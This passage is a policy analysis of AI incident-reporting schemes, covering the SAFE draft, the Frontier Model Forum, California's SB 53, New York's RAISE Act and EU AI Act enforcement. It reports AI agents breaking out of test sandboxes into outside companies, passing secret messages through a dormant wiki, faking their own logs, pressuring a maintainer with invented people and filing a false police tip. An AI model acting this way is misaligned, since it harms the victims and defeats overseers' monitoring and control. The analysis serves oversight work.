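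The 30-day deadline is the weak one because it is "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints". A company that feared a lawsuit could probably cite legal constraints every time. Google took about seven weeks after Irregular's warning to confirm its cases, and might have argued that an exception applied.

Like other reporting deadlines, these would do nothing about an incident that the company had not noticed, such as Anthropic's January intrusion.

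Besides the companies' own reports, SAFE might publish reusable tests, detection rules, recommended configurations and advice on incident response. A recommended configuration for test environments, with a check that the internet connection is closed, could have prevented the summer's break-ins at Irregular.

SAFE has no formal safe harbour, which could keep companies away. By contrast, banks that share suspicions with each other have legal protection, and pilots who report their own mistakes get limited immunity. Axios reports that the alliance is relying instead on the cybersecurity industry's practice of sharing threat information, and an NVIDIA security executive, Julien Soriano, said there had been "very little pushback". That was in the first days of the consultation, however, and companies can agree with a draft without committing to share anything.

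*Safe for Whom?*, a CircleID essay by the pilot and former UN official Gabriel Accascina, discusses the draft. A reader replied by asking what SAFE could offer developers in place of immunity. The reader added that air traffic controllers can see a plane go astray without anyone reporting it, whereas the public learned of the summer's escapes only when companies chose to disclose them. Accascina answered that a common system of record would be better than none. That is a good reason for the public to want SAFE, but it gives a company's lawyers little reason to approve a written account of a break-in within four business days.

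The draft does not seem to have become a working system yet. In early September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed it as the current request for comments, and the alliance does not appear to have announced a final version since. OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies behind the best-known incidents, had not joined the alliance when the draft came out, so they would have had no duty to report to SAFE even if it had been running.

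### Is a confidential exchange a registry?

SAFE would be a registry in the sense used here, because one body would hold copies of everyone's reports. Confidentiality would only limit who could read them, but thieves would still have a single target, and early reports could describe failures that other members had not yet fixed.

The registry would hold fairly little, though, because members would keep most of the evidence. Under the draft, they would preserve prompts, agents' action logs, permissions and credentials after an incident. Justin Boitano of NVIDIA compares this to a flight recorder, with the recorder being the "harness", the software around a model that gives it tools and can monitor everything it does.

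This duty to preserve evidence may help an outside questioner more than the reports would. If a regulator learned in October that one testing firm's environments had been faulty all year, it could ask members to search again for that firm's name, but only if they still had the logs. However, the duty applies after incidents, and the logs of runs that looked uneventful may matter just as much.

SAFE would also have a registry's advantage in finding patterns. If all four of Irregular's clients had reported to it in July, SAFE's analysts could have noticed that they shared a supplier.

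Accascina worries mainly about who would run the body. Pilots send their reports to NASA, which neither regulates nor employs them, while SAFE would consist of participating organisations, with no public institution in NASA's place. The Linux Foundation answers that no single vendor or part of the industry would control SAFE's findings. Accascina also wants lessons to be public by default, with narrow and time-limited exceptions, and does not want the company involved to be the only judge of whether publication is safe. Both points seem right, and the publication rules would be easy to write into the draft.

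The Forum is harder to classify because it says little about storage. It does not collect incident reports as such, but its members have shared collections of jailbreaks, and it intends to host and distribute safety tools, including some too sensitive to release publicly. A store of working jailbreaks for several companies' models would be a registry of hazardous information, and it would attract attackers more than a list of past incidents would.

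### Who neither group reaches

The Forum includes companies with some of the most capable models, and SAFE would include many more of the organisations that use models or sell software built around them.

| | Frontier Model Forum agreement | SAFE draft |
|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since March 2025 | Published for comment in August 2026 |
| Companies | Six large developers | Alliance of more than 120 organisations, without OpenAI or Anthropic at launch |
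| Subject | Vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern | Unauthorised access, breaches of confidential information, certain near misses |
| Deadlines | None published | From "as soon as possible" to 90 days |
| Government | Possible future partner | "Non-controlling" observer |

Microsoft and Amazon belong to both groups. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* also names Mistral, a French developer, as a contributor to the alliance's tools, along with Perplexity, Uber and Visa. A company can join the alliance without agreeing to report under SAFE, so the 120 is an upper limit on how many current members would take part.

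Chinese developers are the largest gap in coverage. The Forum's six members are all American or American-owned, and NVIDIA names no Chinese developer in its announcement. Recruiting Chinese developers into the Forum would be awkward because some members treat them as a threat. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of illicit distillation, and OpenAI has made similar accusations against DeepSeek. Members are unlikely to discuss how to detect distillation with the companies they suspect of it.

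SAFE could still learn something about Chinese models. Most of them have open weights, so anyone can download and run them, and the draft invites cloud providers, businesses that deploy AI and operators of critical infrastructure to take part. A cloud company that ran a DeepSeek model would have the logs if an agent using it broke into another company. The same applies to open-weight models from small developers elsewhere. SAFE would not learn what happened inside the developer, including its test runs and its evaluations of biological or cyber capabilities, and the developer is usually the most important source on hazardous capabilities.

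A government declaration adds some names to the list. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* describes the Paris call of November 2026, in which ten developers promised to allow some independent testing and give early warnings. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere, a Canadian developer outside the Forum. Canada and five other countries signed, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not, and it is unclear how anyone would enforce the promises. An asker could combine the signatories with the Forum's and the alliance's members to make a decent mailing list of Western developers. It would have to write to Chinese developers separately, probably with little hope of a reply.

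### Could a government ask through them?

A government could ask the Forum to forward a question to its members, but would gain little. The government already knows how to contact six of the largest technology companies in the world, and nothing the Forum has published suggests that members would have to answer. In its slides for a NIST workshop in May 2026, the Forum also said that it "is not involved in mandatory incident reporting".

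It keeps the two apart because companies would share fewer jailbreaks if telling a rival about one could trigger a duty to tell a regulator. A federated query need not discourage sharing if each member answers only from its own records. The nine permitted uses also favor this approach, since they do not include informing a government about another member's weaknesses. A regulator that wanted to know about Google's models would presumably have to ask Google, even if Microsoft knew the answer.

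The Forum could help most by defining the terms used in questions to developers. Its members already have working categories for jailbreaks and dangerous capabilities, and a regulator that adopted them would spend less time on disputes over wording.

SAFE's longer list of companies would be more useful for routing questions, particularly to businesses that a regulator had never heard of. Governments would be observers without control, so they could probably propose a question but not insist on a reply. They could also ask SAFE's analysts to count something in the reports already collected, such as how many involved a testing firm. This would be quick, because it takes one search instead of 120. But it would find only what members had noticed and reported, and asking members directly could find more.

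Neither group has the power to demand an answer, but a third body might. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies plan to set up the authority by early 2027. Its model is FINRA, the industry body that regulates US brokerage firms, which can require brokers to hand over records and punish those that refuse. The new body would set standards for reporting safety incidents and for certifying outside auditors, but its founders have not settled its enforcement powers.

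If SAFE could require members to search their logs and let a certified auditor check the search, it would resolve much of the trouble in the summer 2026 replies. But it would have no government oversight, so regulators might have no way to question it. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language account by 李, adds that the planners do not expect to include Meta or many open-weight developers in the first round of assessments, so SAFE's reach would at first be narrower than the Forum's.

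### What rivals may tell each other

Competition law limits what any of these groups can do, because their members compete. Rivals who exchange plans for prices or output risk breaking the law even without a written agreement, and sharing safety information can come close to exchanging such plans. A developer that warns others about an unreleased model's hacking skills also reveals how capable the model is and perhaps when it will be released. The Forum reduces this risk by sharing only narrow categories of information and restricting their use, and it says that its legal arrangements keep the sharing within antitrust law.

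Members seem less sure about sharing information about distillation. According to the Hindustan Times, such sharing remained limited because the companies did not know how much existing antitrust guidance allowed. The difficulty is probably that the suspected copier is both a customer and a competitor. If one company flags an account and the others block it, this could look like an agreement among rivals to shut out a competitor.

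OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not need an antitrust waiver to coordinate on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). A bill from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, would create a narrow antitrust exemption for sharing information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data.

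A regulator that questions each developer separately avoids most of this problem, because rivals don't see each other's answers. It would still need to be careful about what it published, since a table of named companies and the capabilities of their unreleased models would give competitors the same information.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 also shields US companies from liability when they voluntarily share "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures with each other or with the government, and it exempts such exchanges from antitrust law. Indicators are the technical traces that let others recognise an attack, so the Act would probably cover the network addresses and malicious code that an escaped agent had used. It would not obviously cover a finding that a model could help someone grow a dangerous virus. Of the Forum's categories, the Act fits threats best and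 capabilities of concern worst.

The Act's future is uncertain. It lapsed during the government shutdown in autumn 2025 and again in 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for it, has held up a longer renewal because he wants Congress to address free speech concerns at the same time. Industry groups warned that another lapse would endanger Gold Eagle, a Treasury clearinghouse that brings companies and agencies together to find and patch vulnerabilities quickly.

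Congress has since extended the Act to 11 December 2026. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House has passed a defence bill that would renew it until 2035 and add a legal definition of AI. A Senate vote to begin debate on the defence bill failed in July. The Banks–Schiff exemption has reportedly gone into an annual defence bill as well, so both protections may depend on the same stalled legislation. If the Act lapses again, companies could still share information, but their lawyers would have to judge each case without its guarantees, and some companies would probably stop sharing.

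### One flaw, many developers

Outside researchers have the routing problem too. A jailbreak that works on one model often works on others, and the person who finds it has to tell each developer separately. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, from companies' own forms to public databases, and consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations. Researchers had asked the team several times where to send a flaw that affected more than one developer, and the answer was often several places, each with its own form.

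The reporting forms have little in common and range from 7 to 53 fields. Three of the 12 systems let the reporter stay anonymous. Google distinguishes four kinds of prompt attack but accepts only three of them through its vulnerability programme. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. Recipients do not pass reports on by default, so a developer may never hear about a flaw that a competitor fixed months ago.

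Most forms have fields for little more than the model's name, but developers told Longpre and colleagues that they also need the version, how the person accessed the model and where the person is. Claude, for instance, comes in several families, versions and modes, and people use it through Anthropic's website, other software and other companies' products. A developer asked whether "Claude" or "Gemini" has a certain weakness could therefore truthfully give different answers for different versions.

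In response, Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, a system with a single form and six required fields. It turns the answers into a standard report that software can read, and can send it to several developers, coordinators and incident databases at once. Reporters can also download the report and send it themselves, in which case FLARE-AI keeps no copy. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Hugging Face, the OECD and the security organisations CERT and MITRE helped to develop FLARE-AI.

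FLARE-AI grew out of a more ambitious proposal. In March 2025, Longpre and Appel's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* called for a Disclosure Coordination Center that would receive standard reports and route them to everyone affected, including suppliers of training data and sites that host models. Its staff could do more than a form to find out which products contain a given model, which the public often does not know, and to delay publication until every affected company had fixed the flaw. But they would have to keep the reports to do this, including descriptions of flaws that could still be exploited, and the centre would become another registry.

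Researchers could also use FLARE-AI's routing to send questions to developers. A researcher reporting a jailbreak could ask "Does this work on any of your models?", and each developer could test its own models and reply. These replies would be easier to trust than replies about incidents, because the researcher could try the jailbreak on any publicly available model and catch a false "no". Only the developer or an evaluator with access could test an unreleased model.

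## California's reporting law and the breach it did not cover

Members of the Frontier Model Forum share information voluntarily, and SAFE is still a draft, but California already requires reporting by law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025, and since January 2026 it has required the developers of the most powerful models to report their most serious incidents to the state. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, state officials concluded that the law had not required OpenAI to report it.

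### Who must report, and to whom

Coverage depends on computing power. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training, including later fine-tuning, used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A developer whose annual revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeds $500 million is a "large frontier developer" and has further duties, such as publishing a framework on how it manages catastrophic risks. Firms that only test models have no duty to report, so Irregular would not have had to report the summer's break-ins to California even if they had qualified.

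Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to the emergency office need only give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether the event involved the company's internal use of a model. The developer may amend the report later but does not have to, so a company that revised its explanation of why a model misbehaved, as Anthropic did in September, could leave the state with the old one.

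Large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule. This is closer to a standing question than the incident rule is, because it applies even when nothing has gone wrong. However, the act does not explicitly require developers to report that they made no assessment, so if a quarter passed without a summary, the office might not know whether the developer had made no assessment or had failed to send a summary.

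The public sees almost none of this because the reports are exempt from California's public records law, though the office and the attorney general may share incident reports with the Legislature, the governor, federal authorities and other state agencies. Members of the public can also file reports through the portal developers use, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The office must review developers' reports and may review those from the public. Starting in January 2027, it must also produce a yearly report with anonymised totals. If the Hugging Face breach had been reportable, the act would not have given the public any information about it before that yearly report, whereas OpenAI voluntarily announced it within days.

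A large developer that fails to report can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The maximum for one violation is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company subject to the penalty. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold have the same duty to report incidents, but the act sets no penalty if they fail to do so.

The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. A large developer could therefore be penalized for lying to an official about such a risk, which makes a denial slightly more believable. The ban would do little to make answers about ordinary break-ins more believable.

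### The breach, clause by clause

An event is a critical safety incident if it fits any one of four descriptions.

| What the act describes | The Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changing or stealing them, resulting in death or bodily injury | No reported injury, and the agents were after test answers |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | The behaviour fits, but the damage was far too small |
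| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was reported hurt |
| A model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Open to argument |

The law defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. OpenAI's agents did the last two, but nothing published suggests damage close to $1 billion, and a fall in a company's share price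 would not count towards that total.

The deception clause is much harder to dismiss because it requires no injury or damage. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the text excludes only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning the deception. OpenAI designed its test to find out how well the models could hack, and does not seem to have been testing whether they would fake logs.

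OpenAI would still have had good arguments that the law did not require a report. The deception must aim to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, and an agent that falsifies a log to fool a test's scorer may only be cheating on the test. The behaviour must also show "materially increased catastrophic risk", a phrase with no numerical threshold. A lawyer could cite the 700 agents that attacked a real company together as evidence of that increase, but OpenAI could respond that agents hunting for test answers are a long way from causing $1 billion in damage.

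Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency office, told a state Assembly hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold". The outside investigators did not publish their report, the best public evidence for applying the deception clause, until late August. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That statement explains the general policy but does not address the deception clause. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, has opened an investigation into the hack.

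### Was the narrow definition a mistake?

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still thought the law was strong. By September he was arguing that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. That bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits of leading developers' safety practices and a way to shut their models down. Wiener is running for Congress and has a strong incentive to defend his 2024 position, but others agree with him. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, thinks mandatory audits could already have been under way.

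Lawmakers had a wider definition available in New York's original 2025 bill. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the bill covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" when this was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. The Hugging Face breach would have fitted this definition much more easily, although OpenAI could still have disputed the increase in risk. New York later dropped that wording and largely copied California's.

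Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said that when the law passed, no frontier company met its thresholds for an incident report. She added that it was unclear whether anyone was complying.

Newsom's office replied to the criticism that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats evolve. This is only partly true. The act requires the state's Department of Technology to review three definitions every year, all of which concern which models and companies the law covers. The review does not include the definition of a critical safety incident, so the Legislature would have to change that definition without a yearly review to prompt it.

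A better defence is that a broad rule could overwhelm the office with reports. An office that had to review each of the tens of thousands of problematic steps under investigation in September could easily miss the few that mattered. The act's findings also give weight to sparing smaller companies behind the frontier, and the California State Assembly's analysis stresses that the bill requires developers to explain how they manage risk without prescribing standards. These are reasons to leave out failed attempts and trivial cases, but they are much weaker reasons to leave out successful break-ins at outside companies, since the four developers that used Irregular's faulty tests counted only nine such break-ins between them.

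Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two members of Congress who opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that they did not regret it. Khanna would rather have a federal body regulate the training methods that he blames for the breach. Newsom vetoed the bill on the grounds that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. The same objection applies to SB 53, because developers would not have to report a break-in by a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, however much damage it did.

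### OpenAI's request, and what has changed

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI was the first major developer to call for changes to the law. It wanted the state to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation for "potential serious incidents", which it defined as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also asked for stronger protection against models that get around a developer's internal security.

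OpenAI's definition would greatly lower the harm threshold, and the word "could" might also bring in some failed attempts. But it would probably miss the agent that invented people to pressure a software maintainer during the UK institute's test, because that agent was not after confidential information. It would also miss the false tip to the Philadelphia police. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes a passage from the company's post in which OpenAI asks for monitoring but does not mention reporting. Unless lawmakers also changed the reporting clause, a developer could find a break-in through close monitoring and still have no duty to tell the state.

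California does not appear to have amended SB 53 since. Newsom signed two related laws in September, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. One sets up a framework for independent audits of AI systems, and the other creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. These auditors could one day check how thoroughly a developer had searched its logs, but neither law seems to change which incidents a developer must report.

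The state has not published any totals either, and the first are due in 2027. Nobody outside the government seems to know whether the office has received any reports from developers. If the first total is zero, it will mean that no developer reported anything as a critical safety incident, but it will be very little evidence of how often models broke into other people's systems.

New York's version, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final text in March 2026 with California's thresholds for computing power and revenue. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the same exclusion for evaluations in the deception clause, so the Hugging Face breach would probably fall outside this law too. The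 New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, starting when it determines that one has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so. A developer covered by both laws must report first to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, perhaps while still unsure whether an incident has occurred, and then to California within 15 days of discovery. A large developer must also register with New York by 1 January and send both states regular summaries of the risks from internal use. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* puts New York's penalties at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

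### Staff as a second source

Employees may know about incidents that their company has not reported, and SB 53 protects some of those who speak up. A developer may not punish a "covered employee" for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the danger or violation exists. If an employee sues and shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

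Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous disclosures. They must send monthly updates to anyone who uses it and share the disclosures with directors and officers every quarter, withholding each disclosure from any director or officer accused in it.

The protection covers relatively few people, only employees whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. An engineer who came across a break-in while fixing a server might not qualify, though California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations. Staff at an outside testing firm such as Irregular probably would not qualify either, even though Irregular's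 staff knew about Google's break-ins weeks before the public did.

The narrow definition of an incident also limits what covered employees can safely disclose. Since the Hugging Face breach was not reportable, OpenAI's silence about it would not have broken the reporting rule. To be protected, a worried employee would have needed to show a catastrophic danger or some other violation. The most promising argument might have been that OpenAI had failed to follow its own published safety framework, which the act requires large developers to do.

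### Two proposals for reform

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara published by the research organisation GovAI, notes that the public learned of the recent incidents through company announcements, victims, independent researchers and government evaluators. It takes this as evidence of gaps in the existing reporting rules and recommends, among other things, that mandatory reporting include near misses and events during training, evaluation and internal use.

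Of these two extensions, covering near misses would make the bigger difference in California, because SB 53 already applies to internal use and the form asks about it. The Hugging Face breach fell outside the act mainly because the harm was too small. That makes it a near miss by the act's standards, though Hugging Face would be unlikely to call it one. Deciding which near misses count is difficult. Wei and Heim include them in their definition of an incident, but they found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. To limit the paperwork, developers could report each successful break-in individually and only the number of failed attempts.

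GovAI also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. The Hugging Face case is a good argument for them. OpenAI voluntarily let outsiders investigate, but Mission Local reports that they agreed not to examine how effective its safeguards were or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. It says their review covered 26 June to 13 July, which is longer than the week Fortune reported but leaves out May, when OpenAI first detected irregular activity. An investigator with legal authority could have asked what the company knew in May.

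Two more of GovAI's recommendations would help anyone who questions developers. With better attribution, meaning a reliable way to tell whose agent did something, Hugging Face would have known which company to ask. Rules on which data developers must preserve would let a regulator ask about an incident months later. SB 53 requires developers to keep unredacted versions of their published documents for five years, but it sets no such rule for logs of what models did. GovAI also recommends piloting safe harbours to make candid early reports less risky for the companies that make them.

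*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, with Scott Singer as lead writer, largely accepts the law and focuses on how to run it well. It describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence while lawmakers are still unsure what to regulate. The state trusts developers to manage risks and disclose what they find, and government bodies then verify the claims. The idea comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom's government published before the bill passed. *Trust but Verify* treats how to sort incident reports as one of the early choices that will shape the system for years, and accepts that California still needs to make sure it receives enough information on serious incidents.

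The law does little to verify incident reporting. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to check compliance and would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The text supports this objection, since it gives the emergency office no express power to inspect a developer's logs or order a search. Good implementation can't supply that power or remove the injury requirement.

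The office could still use its existing powers to publish its reading of the deception clause, so that developers knew whether a hacking test counts as an evaluation "designed to elicit" faked logs. It may also designate federal laws or guidance with equivalent or stricter reporting standards. Developers could then choose to follow those instead, and any that did would be legally bound to meet them. October's broader federal guidance on control incidents might qualify. But few developers would have much reason to volunteer for a wider duty, and the act does not require the federal standard to include reporting to California.

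### Asking about what fell below the threshold

SB 53's findings list hacking and loss of control among the dangers of advanced AI. But the act tied most of the duty to report to injury or catastrophic damage, so developers did not have to report a model that broke into a company and hurt nobody. An official can reword a question much faster than a legislature can amend a statute. In the week of OpenAI's announcement, an official could have written to every frontier developer to ask whether any of its models had gained access to an outsider's computer system, though SB 53 would not have obliged anyone to answer.

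The law does make one question easier to ask. A developer that has an incident and takes the law seriously must compare the incident with the law's definition and decide whether to report it. A regulator could ask each developer, "How many events have you assessed as possible critical safety incidents and decided not to report, and which condition did each one fail to meet?" Developers should be able to get the answers from a few lawyers and safety staff instead of searching millions of transcripts. The regulator would also learn how each company interprets the exclusion for evaluations.

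Such a count would miss every event that nobody had noticed or thought to assess. It could also discourage developers from writing their assessments down, so the state would probably have to require written assessments before asking for the count.

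## Direct questions from the European Union and the US Congress

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, has had the power to make AI developers answer questions since 2 August 2026. California can require a developer to report a serious incident, but its emergency office has no express power to make a developer answer a question. Members of Congress questioned OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026, in letters that had no legal force of their own.

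### How the Commission can ask

The EU's AI Act covers any company (a "provider") that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters. Since August 2025, providers have had duties such as keeping technical documentation. Those whose models pose "systemic risk" (a risk of large-scale harm) must also assess and reduce that risk. The European Commission's AI Office enforces these rules. Models that went on the market before August 2025 have a transitional period. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog, advises providers to work out which of their models the AI Office can already act on.

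The European Commission's *Article 91*, which gives the law as amended up to 27 July 2026, allows the Commission to request the documentation that a provider has to keep and any other information it needs to judge whether the provider is complying with the Act. A panel of independent scientists can also ask the Commission to send a request. In each request the Commission must state the legal basis and purpose, specify the information it wants, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The provider must then supply the information. Its lawyers may send the reply, but the company remains responsible for any errors in it.

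Unlike Anthropic's general appeal to other laboratories in July, a request like this has set wording, a deadline and an address for replies, but it can only go to a provider. Irregular tests other companies' models, so the Commission probably could not have used Article 91 to question it. The Commission could instead have asked each provider which outside firms ran its tests, then questioned the clients of any firm that was named repeatedly.

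The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The 7% maximum quoted in some press reports applies to other breaches of the Act. As The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* points out, refusing a request is an offence in itself, so the Commission would not have to prove that the company had broken any other rule.

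Companies can also be liable for careless answers, since the Commission may fine a provider that "intentionally or negligently" gives incomplete information. A penalty for lying should raise h, the chance that a developer admits an incident it has found. A penalty for carelessness should also raise d, the chance that the developer finds the incident. Negligence could be hard to distinguish from an honest mistake made in a hurry, and a regulator might call Anthropic's failure to find the fourth intrusion in July either one. Developers may also respond to the risk of a fine by letting lawyers hedge every reply so heavily that they admit very little.

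Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission must give a provider at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings before fining it, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years to fine a provider for a wrong answer. Each formal request restarts that period, up to a limit of about ten years. The Commission can also reopen a case it closed on the basis of incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. A developer that later finds a mistake in its reply therefore has a good reason to correct it.

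The regulation also provides for sharing information in real time or near real time through interfaces between the provider's software and the Commission's. The Commission could in principle use these interfaces to request regular figures, such as a daily count of attempts to leave a test environment, but its resources are currently limited. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported in July that the unit responsible for evaluating the most advanced models employed 36 people. Five members of the European Parliament had warned in May that the office's resources did not match its tasks.

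The AI Office also accepts confidential tips. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes a tool that lets people working with providers securely report possible violations. That wording might include a testing firm's staff, whom California's whistleblower protections probably don't cover.

### What OpenAI reported to Brussels

Providers of models with systemic risk must also report serious incidents without being asked. The Act requires them to send the AI Office relevant information and possible corrective measures "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, but sets no number of days. The voluntary Code of Practice, which most of these providers have signed, gives them five days for a cybersecurity breach and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or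 the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

In November 2025 the Commission published a template for these reports and explained that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing. This is much weaker than a safe harbour, because the Commission has not promised to refrain from using the report against the company.

OpenAI notified the European Commission about the Hugging Face breach, which California decided its own law did not cover. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, confirmed the notice on 23 July, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. Whether the notice met a five-day deadline would depend on when OpenAI realised that the agent in Hugging Face's systems was its own. A week after Regnier's statement, officials said that OpenAI and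 Anthropic had both told them about their incidents before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. But Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog".

It is less clear what OpenAI reported after that. On 5 September it confirmed outside researchers' finding that its agents had been using a dormant German-language wiki to pass messages to each other. Two days later Regnier said that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI, but declined to say when. The Next Web took this to be a report about the wiki. But on 18 September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident, and that the Commission had received no formal report about the agents' activity at RubyGems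 either. Regnier did not specify the incident in the remarks quoted in Swissinfo's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI*, so he may have meant the Hugging Face breach.

If Euractiv is right, OpenAI reported only the most serious of its known incidents, which suggests that it reads "serious incident" narrowly. The company said that its agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm claims that they had tried to exploit security flaws. A developer that cannot confirm an incident has a reason not to report it. Even without a report, the Commission can use Article 91 to ask what the company knows and how it decided that the event was not reportable.

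### The requests of August to October

The Commission sent its first formal requests in August. Borak (2026) reported in the regulatory news service MLex on 26 August that they had gone to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia. According to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), the Commission confirmed the number on 1 September without naming the companies, and Regnier said most of the questions were about safety and copyright.

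Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euractiv, describes two separate sets of letters. More than 30 companies received letters about copyright, while selected developers of the most advanced models received questions about security. Treating the two sets as one may make the safety questions sound more widespread than they were. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said the security letters had not gone to every provider because the Commission had already been in close contact with some of them. This could make the replies hard to compare, since some companies would have answered a formal request backed by possible fines and others would have answered in conversation.

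The security questions covered how developers protect models from theft by people or other AI systems, what access outside evaluators get, what developers do with evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. These are all questions about safeguards, and as reported, none was about whether a model had ever got into someone else's systems. Google had not yet confirmed its three break-ins when the letters went out, and if it received one, it could perhaps have answered truthfully without mentioning them.

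*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked outside organisations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office judged these insufficient. Virkkunen did not name the companies when she told the Act's scientific panel on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. She said one topic was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. According to the European Commission, the panel met that day specifically to discuss incidents in which developers lost control of their models.

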